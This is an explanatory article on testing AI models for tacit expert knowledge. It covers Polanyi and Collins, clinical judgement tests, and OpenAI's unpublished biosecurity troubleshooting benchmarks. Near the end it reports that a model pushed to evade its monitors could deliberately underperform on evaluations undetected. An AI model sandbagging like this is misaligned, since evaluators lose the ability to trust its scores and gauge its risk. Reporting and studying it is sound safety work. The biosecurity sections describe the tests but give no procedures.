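# Testing AI systems on tacit expert knowledge

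## What tacit knowledge is and why written tests struggle with it

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not stated, or cannot fully state, in words. An experienced doctor may see at a glance that a patient is seriously ill. If a student asks how, the doctor can name only a few signs, perhaps the patient's skin colour and breathing. But some people with those signs are fine, so a student who relies on those signs alone will make mistakes that the doctor would not.

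Companies that build AI systems want to know whether their models have tacit knowledge, since much skilled work depends on it, in laboratories and law offices as much as in hospitals. It is hard to test for because testers normally grade a model by comparing its answers with correct ones that somebody has written down, and people have mostly not written this knowledge down.

### Knowing more than one can tell

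The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he wrote, "We can know more than we can tell." His earlier article, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), explains why more fully. A cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular adjustments without attending to them. People can say what they are attending to, but they are unsure, or entirely ignorant, of what they merely rely on. Turning attention to the parts tends to ruin the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball.

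Polanyi argued that recognition works the same way. People pick out a familiar face at once, but their description of it would usually fit millions of others. The British police of the time had a slide file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness gave them only one clue among others. Polanyi said the same of medical diagnosis. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside.

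Polanyi allowed that tacit knowledge could become explicit. Studies of motion might one day identify some of the muscular acts in cycling, but his point was that cyclists could already perform them without being able to say what they were. He also thought that instruction always leaves a gap that pupils have to close by their own effort.

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something well. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent might memorise and recite them all and still play badly, because he also has to see which maxim fits the position and how to apply it. A further maxim about when to apply the first ones would raise the same problem, as would any maxim added after that. Ryle concluded that experts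 in such fields "can only show what they know".

Philosophers still dispute whether knowing how to do something differs from knowing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the main reply to those who say it does, which is that knowing how to swim consists in knowing that such-and-such is a way to swim, provided that one grasps this fact in a practical way. The proviso is needed because a learner whose instructor points at a swimmer and says "that is a way in which you could swim too" now knows something true about how to swim, but may still drown. The two camps mostly disagree about how to describe what the learner lacks. Their dispute makes little difference to test design, since on either view a candidate who recites the facts has not yet shown that they can do the thing.

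### Relational, somatic and collective

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University who has studied tacit knowledge for more than 50 years, thinks the term covers three different things. He explains how he separates them in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book on the subject.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody is keeping it secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to be told. In an example reported by the New York Times (2026), a start-up called Transfyr filmed Charlie Low, a technician whose colleagues credited her with "magic hands", as she extracted RNA from cells. The recordings showed that she let one reaction run for 120 seconds instead of the prescribed 90 because she started her timer late. She did not know she was doing this, and the extra time improved the result. Now that someone has noticed, the protocol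 can specify 120 seconds.

Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body, such as balancing on a bicycle (the standard example) or keeping a steady hand at the laboratory bench. Collins holds that science can in principle explain this kind too, though reading the explanation would not teach anyone to ride.

Collective tacit knowledge is a sense of what a community counts as good or fitting, which people gain by living and working in it. In Collins's example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. Similarly, a martial artist could win by hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but that would be wrong by the standards of the community of fighters. Collins sees no way to make this kind of knowledge explicit by building incrementally on what is known now, although he allows that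 some genius may find one tomorrow.

The three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the learner, who in each case has to spend time with someone who has the knowledge. The third kind is the most contested. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that Collins has evidence only of people interacting, and wrongly infers from it the existence of something that belongs to the group itself. Testers can partly set this dispute aside, because they can measure whether members of a field agree in their judgements without settling what that agreement consists of.

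### The laser that nobody could build from print

Collins's best-known evidence comes from his first published paper, *The TEA Set* (1974). The TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure, was announced by a Canadian defence laboratory early in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later those of the North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Nobody he interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Second-hand instruction did not help much either. Two respondents described failing to learn from people who "had all the particulars" but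 had never built the device.

This was partly because competitors were reticent. One told Collins that he gave visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". It was also partly because the successful builders did not know which features mattered. One laboratory passed on a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One group that tried to follow the equations could not make the electrodes at all. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

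Collins explained decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), that anyone working from the circuit diagram naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long, which gave it too much inductance (opposition to a change in current) for the laser to fire. People who had been to a working laboratory built a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, as they had seen others do.

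That detail can now be stated in a sentence, and Collins himself later classified much of what the laser builders knew as relational. The study is therefore strong evidence that scientific papers leave out important details, but much weaker evidence that any knowledge about the laser could not be put into words. It also covers a handful of laboratories in a very new field, which Collins admitted was probably unusually well suited to his thesis. He did not claim that it was impossible to build the laser from written sources alone.

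In a later case, physicists in Moscow measured how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal, and Western laboratories needed about 20 years to match the figure. They succeeded in 1999, when a member of the Moscow team was working with a group in Glasgow. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, used the episode to classify what scientists pass on to each other during such visits. One category is "unrecognized knowledge", where a scientist does something in a certain way without realising that it matters, and the visitor picks up the habit without either noticing. Collins observed that much of this knowledge becomes recognised as the field matures, and people can then pass it on without meeting.

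### How testers normally examine a model

A test of an AI model usually consists of questions and an answer key. For longer answers, testers replace the key with a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points attached. The model's score means little by itself, so testers compare it with the score expected from guessing and with an expert baseline, the score human experts get on the same questions.

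Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, built a test on this pattern. They took recent social-science papers, cut each down to a short pitch containing only the research question and the theoretical framing, and asked which of four tiers of journal had published it. In management research they used 120 pitches, 30 from each tier, so guessing would score 25%. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6%, excluding ties. Eleven models that were leading in March 2026 averaged 31.1%. A small model the team had trained on several thousand earlier pitches, each labelled with its tier, scored 59.2%.

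Four terms describe what can go wrong with numbers like these.

Reliability is whether repeated gradings agree. Gong and colleagues measured agreement among their human raters using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was between 0.03 and 0.05. The expert baseline was also weak because each pitch had only about three expert ratings, so the "majority" was often two people.

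A test is valid if it measures what it is said to measure. This one is said to measure scientific taste, but its answer key records the tier of the journal where each paper appeared, and journals also weigh methods and results, which the pitches left out. Gong and colleagues treat the tier as a proxy for a field's judgement, not as the true quality of the idea. The trained model clearly predicts journal tiers better than the editors did, but it had practised on thousands of labelled examples of this exact task, so its better predictions don't establish that it has better taste.

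Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. The team used only papers published after 30 June 2025 to limit contamination, but could not rule it out for commercial models, whose developers do not disclose everything they train on.

A test is saturated when it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. This happens when all the good models score close to the maximum. It can also happen well below the maximum if the answer key contains errors, because correct answers to the affected questions earn no credit.

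### The articulation problem

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model shares a veteran technician's sense of why experiments fail. The tester asks the technician about past failures and writes the causes into an answer key. The questions may still be hard and informative, because the technician may never have mentioned these causes to anyone and they may not appear in any book. But the key leaves out whatever the technician could not put into words. A test made this way seems able to cover knowledge that could be written down but hadn't been, which Collins calls relational. It will largely miss what he calls collective knowledge, and it captures at most a description of somatic skill.

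That is somewhat too strong for questions about single cases. A technician can write down that a bad reagent killed a particular batch of cells without explaining how she spotted it, as long as she was right about that batch. Similarly, anyone can write down the best move in a chess puzzle once it is known, even though the skill of finding it can't be written down. The problem is worse for rubrics. They are used to grade answers their writers have never seen, so the writers must state in general terms what makes an answer good, and anything they can't state doesn't affect the grade.

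*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how much written criteria and automatic checks miss on 42 tasks, such as predicting which academic papers win prizes or which code changes a project accepts. It compares a model that saw only scores on the criteria and checks with a model trained on the texts themselves. In coding, mathematics, law and journalism, the criteria and checks captured at least 85% of the preference that the second model could predict. In a group of fields that includes peer review and creative writing, the figure was between 61% and 85%. The gap tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement, as Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge would suggest. The paper does not call the gap tacit knowledge. The gap may partly reflect the limits of the language models that wrote and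 applied the criteria, though the paper tests for this and also estimates the value of criteria that its search missed.

Knowledge that experts fail to articulate can sometimes be written down by someone, or something, else. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o examples of how novice and expert mathematics tutors had responded to children's mistakes, and had it write out the steps that the experts seemed to follow. Novices who received these steps came closer to expert scores than novices who received steps drawn from interviews with expert tutors. GPT-4o also rated the responses, which is a reason for some caution, although the team checked its ratings against those of human tutors.

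### Using verdicts in place of rules

The main reply to the articulation problem starts from Polanyi's own examples. A witness who cannot describe a face may still pick the man out of an identification parade. Experts can likewise often recognise good work that they cannot define, so a test can use their verdicts and never ask for the rule. Failing that, it can use questions whose answers have stayed out of print, or let events decide. The cases in the following sections rely on four substitutes for a complete key:

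- Panel votes. Testers put the same question to a group of specialists and give an answer credit according to how many of them chose it, as some tests of clinical judgement do.
- Unpublished questions. Experts write down things that they know from practice and that nobody has published, and the testers keep the questions private. OpenAI's troubleshooting questions about laboratory work are an example. A full key does exist here, so the method is aimed at relational knowledge, and it lasts only as long as the questions stay out of training data.
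- Preferences between whole works. An expert reads two legal drafts, say, and picks the better one, with no list of criteria required.
- Results in the physical world. Somebody carries out the procedure, and it works or it does not.

Verdicts are only as good as the agreement behind them. The management researchers in Gong's study hardly agreed at all. The tutors who checked the ratings for Cho and colleagues did much better on whether a response was useful: the average of six tutors had a reliability of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On whether a response sounded human it was about 0.6. (Averaging over six people raises such figures, so they are not directly comparable with Gong's.)

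Collins and a co-author, Thorne, doubt that a model could pick up a community's verdicts in the first place. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises their view that scientists decide which papers to take seriously through talk within small, closed groups, and that language models cannot currently access that talk. Gong's trained model is some evidence against their view, since it learned a good deal about what fields reward from the published record alone. But it did not have to judge a live dispute, where Collins would expect the talk to matter most.

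Physical results avoid many of these difficulties because they don't depend on anyone's taste. They also guard against a common abuse of the idea of tacit skill. In 1993 the psychologist Frances Rauscher reported that listening to Mozart briefly improves reasoning. When other researchers failed to find the effect, she answered that they were not good enough at running the experiment, and the argument went on for years before the evidence turned out to be slight. The laser builders could not give that sort of reply, because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins found no such test for early gravitational-wave detectors, because physicists still disagreed about whether a working detector should detect anything.

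## Scoring against a panel of experts: clinical judgement tests

Psychologists and medical educators were testing unstated knowledge decades before AI developers did. Employers wanted people with good judgement, and medical schools wanted to know whether their students were learning to reason like experienced doctors. Testers in both fields collected experts' answers to particular cases and graded candidates by how closely their answers matched the experts', rather than by a set of rules.

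### Tacit-knowledge inventories

The psychologists Richard Wagner and Robert Sternberg published an influential early test of this kind in *Practical Intelligence in Real-World Pursuits* (1985). They used "tacit knowledge" to mean practical know-how that a job requires but that people seldom state or teach. Their definition is looser than Polanyi's, and Collins would probably call much of this knowledge relational, since a good mentor could pass it on in a sentence.

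Each question describes a situation at work and lists possible responses. In one, the candidate imagines being a psychology professor in their second year who has published two unrelated articles, has no research grant and hopes to get tenure. The candidate then rates the importance of options such as applying for a grant, improving their teaching and joining a university committee. Most of the options are reasonable, so nobody can score well just by spotting the silly ones.

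Wagner and Sternberg first scored the answers by checking which ratings correlated with greater experience. Later inventories were scored by how close each candidate's ratings were to the average ratings of a group of experts. Suppose the experts' average rating is 6 out of 7 for the grant application and 2 for the committee. A candidate who answers 5 and 4 is one point away on the grant application and two on the committee. A smaller total distance means a better score.

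The early results looked promising. Among a small group of bank managers, scores correlated at 0.48 with merit-based pay rises, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among undergraduates, scores correlated only weakly with those on a verbal reasoning test. Sternberg took such results as evidence of a "practical intelligence" separate from general intelligence, the broad ability that explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

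Gottfredson (2003) rejected this theory in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory*, a review of the book in which Sternberg and his colleagues set it out. She argued that the theory's two main propositions are plausible only if one ignores considerable evidence against them, and that its empirical claims rest largely on selective reporting. General intelligence already predicts how well people do in most jobs, so a new test is useful only if it improves on that prediction. It is also hard to show that two abilities are separate by studying students at a selective university, because they all have high general intelligence, which leaves little variation for the inventory scores to correlate with. Barrett, Kramen and Lueke (2003) doubted that the claims to validity made for several newer concepts of intelligence would survive a challenge in court.

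Sternberg defended his research in a reply in the same journal. His group later gave new inventories to several samples and reported that practical and general intelligence overlapped somewhat but were not the same. That reasonably answers the claim that the two are identical, but it does less to show how much an employer who already had an intelligence score would learn from an inventory. AI developers face a similar problem. Stronger models do better on nearly every test, so developers may learn little from a high score on a test of judgement that they couldn't have guessed from a general benchmark.

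### The script concordance test

Around 2000, Bernard Charlin of the University of Montreal and his colleagues developed the script concordance test for doctors, which also uses experts' answers as its key. A "script" is a doctor's organised knowledge of an illness: who tends to get it, how it starts and which findings go with it. Doctors build up scripts by seeing patients, and use them to decide what a new finding means. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) explain in *Script Concordance Tests* that the test covers only this interpretive step of clinical reasoning.

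Each question gives a vignette (a short description of a patient), a hypothesis and a new finding. In an invented example, a 58-year-old man becomes suddenly breathless two days after a hip operation. The doctor is considering a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and then finds that the patient has a swollen calf. The candidate rates how this finding affects the hypothesis on a five-point scale from −2 (almost ruled out) to +2 (almost certain), where 0 means no effect. Other questions ask whether the finding makes a treatment or an investigation more or less appropriate.

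A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions, each working alone. Panels usually have at least ten members. The scoring rule is:

credit for an answer = panel votes for that answer ÷ panel votes for the most popular answer

If ten doctors answer the embolism question, the votes and credits might be:

| Answer | Panel votes | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (almost ruled out) | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (less likely) | 0 | 0 |
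| 0 (no difference) | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| +1 (more likely) | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| +2 (almost certain) | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

The candidate's final score is their average credit over all the questions, usually given as a percentage.

A typical expert scores below 100% on this scale. The ten doctors in the example would earn 7.67 points between them, an average of 77%. If the tester leaves out each doctor's own vote when scoring that doctor, which is fairer, the average falls to 70%. A candidate gets 100% only by picking the most popular answer every time, and real experts sometimes disagree with their colleagues. So a candidate who was merely very good at guessing the most popular answer would outscore most of the panel.

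Scores rise with experience. Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, gave 155 people 90 questions about treating cancer with radiation and kept 70 for the final analysis. Medical students averaged 51.6%, residents (doctors training in the specialty) 71.2% and specialists 76.7%. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the questions rank the same people, was 0.90 out of a possible 1. Roberti, Roberti and colleagues (2016), in *Script concordance test in medical schools in Brazil*, found a similar pattern among students answering questions on internal medicine. Those who had not yet started clinical training averaged 51.6%, compared with 63.4% for those who had.

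Scores from different tests are not directly comparable, because they depend on the questions and on how much each panel disagreed. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* (Nseir, Elkalioubie and colleagues, 2017) compared script concordance scores with scores on short written answers about clinical cases for around 520 students in Lille. The students scored higher on the script concordance questions in cardiology (13.5 out of 20, against 11.4 for written answers) but slightly lower in gynaecology (10.8 against 11.4).

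### Language models take the test

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues published the main study of language models on these questions in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They assembled 750 questions from ten datasets covering several countries and specialties. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, notes that nine of the ten datasets had never been released, so contamination was less of a worry than with published exam questions. For comparison, the ten datasets together included answers from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (senior doctors responsible for patients' care).

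PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the published results for ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The models matched or beat the students on several of the datasets but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Their scores were also much lower than their usual scores on multiple-choice medical exams.

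The models chose −2 and +2 too often, and were especially bad at recognising findings that shouldn't change anything. In The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, McCoy said that about 30% of the questions contained an irrelevant finding, and that models treated it as significant about 90% of the time. These mistakes could explain a lot of the shortfall. A model that scored zero on each of them would lose 27 percentage points (90% of 30%), although in practice it would get some partial credit.

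McCoy's team interprets this as overconfidence. Another possible explanation is that models have seen many exam questions in training, where most details are there for a reason, and may have learned to assume that every new finding matters. A model with this habit might do better on a ward, where nobody has chosen the finding as the subject of a question. But irrelevant findings are common on wards too, and a doctor who reacted to all of them would order many unnecessary tests.

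The University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) adds that some changes meant to improve models' reasoning made their overconfidence worse. The scores only partly fit this. GPT-4o beat o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, but o3 also works this way and scored highest.

All these models are now old, so their 2025 scores shouldn't be read as a limit on what AI can do. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) included the 750 questions in a suite of 30 medical benchmarks and tested 61 models, among them GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Its main ranking uses each model's win rate, the share of other models that it beats, averaged over the benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the benchmarks that a program can grade without another model's judgement, which include the script concordance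 questions. But a win rate compares models only with one another, so this ranking can't show whether newer models have caught up with attending physicians.

A different kind of test points to a similar weakness in somewhat newer models. In 2026, Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reported on 21 models that were getting better at diagnosis when they had comprehensive patient information. When information was missing, they still did poorly at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms.

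McCoy's questions are public, so outsiders can check the results, as Warner and colleagues' use of them shows. But this also creates a growing risk of contamination, so a big improvement in scores from now on would be somewhat ambiguous.

### What agreement with the panel is worth

The scoring rule treats disagreement among the experts as information about the case. This is attractive where doctors are uncertain, because an ordinary answer key would mark a reasonable minority opinion wrong. But the rule gives the same credit for matching an expert's mistake as for matching a reasonable minority opinion. In the embolism example, the doctor who answered 0 might have had a good reason or might have misread the question, and a candidate who gives the same answer gets 0.17 either way.

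The problem gets worse when the panel splits. If five doctors answer −1 and five answer +1, both answers earn full credit, even though the same finding can't make an embolism both more and less likely. Test designers can discard such questions, and some AI developers also keep only the questions on which experts agree. This makes the answer key less ambiguous, but it may remove the questions where judgement matters most.

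Some of the disagreement may also come from how doctors describe a change in probability, rather than from their medical judgement. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of an embolism at 30%, and the new finding is three times as common in patients with an embolism as in those without one. By Bayes' rule, the odds triple from 0.43 to 1.29, so the chance rises to about 56%. Two doctors could agree on all of that and still choose different answers, because one considers this a modest rise and the other a large one.

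The rule can also reward caution. Suppose a test has five questions. On four of them the panel's votes match those in the table, and on the fifth seven doctors choose +2 and three choose +1. A candidate who can tell that each finding supports the hypothesis, but not how strongly, would score 89% by answering +1 every time and 60% by answering +2 every time. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to Validity in the Use and Interpretation of Script Concordance Test Scores*, warned that candidates could benefit from avoiding the ends of the scale. Whether this raises their scores depends on how often panels choose the extreme answers. Tacit-knowledge inventories scored by distance from the experts' answers have a similar flaw, because a candidate who always answers 4 on a seven-point scale is never more than three points away.

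This complicates the results for language models, because a developer could probably raise a model's score by telling it to use −2 and +2 sparingly, without improving its grasp of medicine. But habitual overconfidence is a fault in a doctor, so it isn't obvious that a test should ignore it. I would give more weight to the models' trouble with irrelevant findings than to their overall scores, because that trouble is harder to explain as a disagreement over what "almost certain" means.

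The size and make-up of the panel matter too. *ER-Reason* (2025) wrote questions of this type from real emergency-room cases, but used only three emergency physicians because specialists' time is scarce. If the three physicians give three different answers, the standard rule counts three of the five options as fully correct. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* replaced the panel with six language models, which answered 32 questions that ChatGPT-4o had written for medical students. That might be good enough for practice material, but it would be nearly worthless as a test of AI, since a model would earn credit for sharing other models' mistakes.

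The deeper question is whether agreeing with a panel amounts to expertise. Fournier and his co-authors are candid that this is an inference: they take close agreement as a sign that a candidate is making the best use of the information. The rise in scores from students to specialists supports them, but less than it seems to. Specialists wrote the key, so other specialists would tend to score well even if the whole specialty shared a mistaken belief. A stronger check would be to compare the panel's answers with what the patients turned out to have. (Ordinary answer keys have faults of their own. A physician who reviewed samples of well-known medical benchmarks for Warner and colleagues found questions that nobody could answer, because they referred to a missing photograph or heart tracing.)

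Agreement with the panel is a fairly direct measure of collective tacit knowledge, because a community of doctors partly determines what counts as a sensible reaction to a finding. The test captures this kind of knowledge better than a rulebook could. It doesn't test whether candidates can notice the important signs themselves, because the vignette's author has already picked them out and described them.

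### Checklists and global ratings

Medical schools also test students by watching them work. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates move between timed stations, and at many of them they interview or examine an actor playing a patient. Examiners can score candidates with a checklist of specific actions, such as asking about allergies. They can also give a global rating, an overall judgement of how well the candidate did.

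*OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (Hodges et al., 1999) compared checklists with global ratings. Fourteen medical students on clinical placements, 14 family-medicine residents and 14 practising family physicians each interviewed two actors for 15 minutes. The practising physicians scored significantly higher than the students and residents on the global ratings, but significantly lower on the checklists.

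A likely reason is that experienced doctors ask fewer questions. They form a hypothesis early and look for information that would confirm or exclude it, so they skip items that a student works through in order. A checklist counts each skipped item as a failure, even when the doctor judged that it wasn't worth asking about.

Later evidence is more favourable to checklists. When other researchers used both methods to score internal-medicine residents in four successive years of training, global ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one of 27 stations. At 13 stations, both rose equally. A review of 45 studies also concluded that the case for checklists was stronger than many educators had thought. The reversal that Hodges and colleagues found is therefore a risk that probably depends on what the checklist contains. An efficient expert will lose marks on a list of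 everything a thorough beginner should ask, but may not if the list is limited to the few things a good doctor would never miss.

A study of 96 medical students at eight stations found global ratings about as reliable as checklists. Some examiners used only checklists and others gave only a single overall rating, so filling in the checklist could not influence the rating. However, the overall ratings still relied on examiners' impressions, and a confident manner can make a good impression even when a student's clinical work is not good.

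Both problems also arise in AI testing, where developers often grade long answers with rubrics that work much like checklists. The bias that Hodges and colleagues found would probably help language models, which can easily cover every item on a list, while an expert who writes three well-chosen sentences loses points.

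## OpenAI's unpublished tests of laboratory know-how

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, tests its models on laboratory know-how. A high score is a warning sign, because it suggests that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. OpenAI reports the scores in system cards, the safety documents it issues with new models. It built two of the tests specifically to measure tacit knowledge, and has not published their questions.

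### Why OpenAI tests troubleshooting

OpenAI classifies its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In biology and chemistry, a model counts as High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It counts as Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole process without human help.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied its flagship model in September, gives the reasoning behind the High-level tests. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main bottlenecks for a novice is learning to work in a wet lab (where people handle cells, liquids and other biological material), especially acquiring tacit knowledge and learning to troubleshoot.

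Anyone can download a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, but protocols leave things out, as the papers on the TEA laser did. When an experiment fails, an experienced scientist usually has some idea which step to suspect, and if she doesn't, she can ask a colleague. A novice working alone has neither the experience to identify the likely step nor a colleague to ask. A model that could give the colleague's answer would remove part of that obstacle.

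A model could do well on written questions and still be of limited use to a novice, who would have to notice what had gone wrong, describe it accurately and then carry out the advice. OpenAI accepts that laboratory studies could change its conclusions. A trial with 153 novices, described in the next section, examined a model's usefulness to novices more directly.

### Sixty questions written with Gryphon Scientific

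OpenAI made one of its two tests with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. This test has 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. The questions cover all five stages into which OpenAI divides the making of a biological threat, and focus on points where someone without tacit knowledge or troubleshooting skill would get stuck.

OpenAI intended the tacit-knowledge questions to be obscure to anyone outside the field. Someone who wanted the answers would have to track down the authors of the relevant papers, or know people who work on the subject. It intended the troubleshooting questions to be obscure to anyone who had not tried the protocol themselves. (A kitchen equivalent would be a question about why a sauce has split, where the right option is a cause that cooks discover for themselves and recipes don't mention.)

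The threshold is 80%, or 48 questions, which is the score experts reach when OpenAI takes their most common answer to each question. If two of five experts choose the right option and the other three each choose a different wrong one, the group gets the question right even though most of its members got it wrong. A typical expert working alone might well score below 80%. OpenAI scores models in a similar way, by putting each question to the model 32 times and marking the most common answer. That makes the comparison reasonably fair, but a user who asks a model only once might get a worse answer than the score suggests.

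### TroubleshootingBench

For the other test, TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering to write down protocols they had personally used, with the exact steps, equipment and reagents. Anyone who had adapted a protocol from a publication had to significantly change at least several steps, so that a model could not just recall the published version.

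The scientists then wrote three questions about each protocol. For each question, they introduced a subtle or realistic mistake, such as a poor technique for homogenising a sample (breaking it up into an even mixture), and described how the experiment failed as a result. The candidate has to work out what went wrong and write a short answer. After other experts reviewed the material, the test contained 52 protocols and 156 questions.

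Planting the fault in a protocol is a neat way to get an answer key, because the authors then know the cause of the failure, which people investigating a real failure may never find out. However, the same symptom can have several causes, and a candidate who names a different but plausible one may get no credit. The card also doesn't mention anyone running the faulty protocols to check that they fail as described, so the key seems to depend on the authors' experience and the reviewers' agreement.

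Twelve other experts with PhDs took the test. OpenAI set the threshold at their 80th percentile score, 36.4%. Experts evidently find it hard to diagnose problems in one another's procedures.

### Astra's results

OpenAI also runs two High-level tests built from other organisations' questions.

OpenAI made ProtocolQA Open-Ended by removing the answer options from a set of multiple-choice questions by FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science. Each of the 108 questions contains a well-known published protocol with an egregious error introduced, along with a description of the result. Candidates have to explain in their own words how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of wet-lab experience provided the human scores.

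The other test consists of 322 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. PhD-level virologists, including some PhD candidates, wrote and reviewed them. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements. Test-takers get credit only if they select every true statement and no false ones, so scores are lower than accuracy on individual statements. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a seven-statement question completely right only about 21% of the time (0.8^7), if their mistakes were independent. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%. The 78th percentile was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounds to 31% and uses as its threshold.

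| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon set | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| SecureBio's virology test | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |

OpenAI counts this as three passes out of four and, as a precaution, treats Astra as High. In both columns, Astra clears the thresholds on TroubleshootingBench and the virology test by a wide margin and misses the threshold on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. The Gryphon set is the only test where the result depends on how refusals are treated.

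### Counting refusals as correct

For some questions about work that could be used for either research or harm, OpenAI trains its models to refuse or to give a safe but incomplete answer. Ordinary marking gives such replies no credit, so a low score can result from withheld answers rather than a lack of knowledge. OpenAI therefore uses automatic probes to identify these replies and also calculates a refusal-adjusted score, which counts all of them as correct.

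On the Gryphon set, 63.33% is 38 questions and 90.00% is 54, so the adjustment adds 16 questions. Astra got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%. To reach the threshold of 48, it would have needed to get 10 of the 16 right. Its score on the whole test would depend on what it knew about those 16:

- If it got none of them right, it would score 63%.
- If it guessed, it would get about four right and score 70%.
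- If it did as well as on the questions it answered, it would get about 14 right and score 86%.
- If it got all of them right, it would score 90%.

OpenAI describes the adjusted score as a conservative upper bound. It is conservative for safety, because overestimating a danger leads to unneeded precautions rather than missing ones. But it can overstate a model's expertise, since a model that refused every question would get an adjusted score of 100%.

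On 30 October 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that only approved organisations can use. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as Astra, with no further training, but refuses less often. It refused 9.4% of the Gryphon questions, compared with 29.2% for Astra, and scored 78.3%, or 85.0% with refusals counted as correct.

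GPT-Rosalind-6 got 47 of the 60 questions right, and the adjustment for its four refusals added four more. It refused 12 fewer questions than Astra and got nine more right. If the two models did equally well on the questions that both answered, GPT-Rosalind-6 got about nine of the 12 extra questions right, or 75%. At that rate, it would also get three of the four it refused right, for a total of 50 out of 60, or 83%. This is a rough estimate, since the same model can give different answers on different runs. But it suggests that OpenAI was right to put Astra above the threshold, though by about two questions rather than the six that the adjusted score implies.

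OpenAI could avoid most of this guesswork by giving the questions to a "helpful-only" model, a version that does not refuse, as it already does for its Critical-level tests. But a helpful-only model isn't a perfect substitute. On one of those tests, which involves predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and Astra scored 0.40.

The adjustment also can't correct for a model that answers badly on purpose. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught. That was in an artificial set-up, not the biology tests, but a model that did the same on the Gryphon set would appear not to know the answers.

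### The Gryphon set from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, scored 69% on the Gryphon set. Astra's unadjusted score is lower than that, more than two years later.

| Model | Released | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 69% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | 79.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | 69.2% | – |
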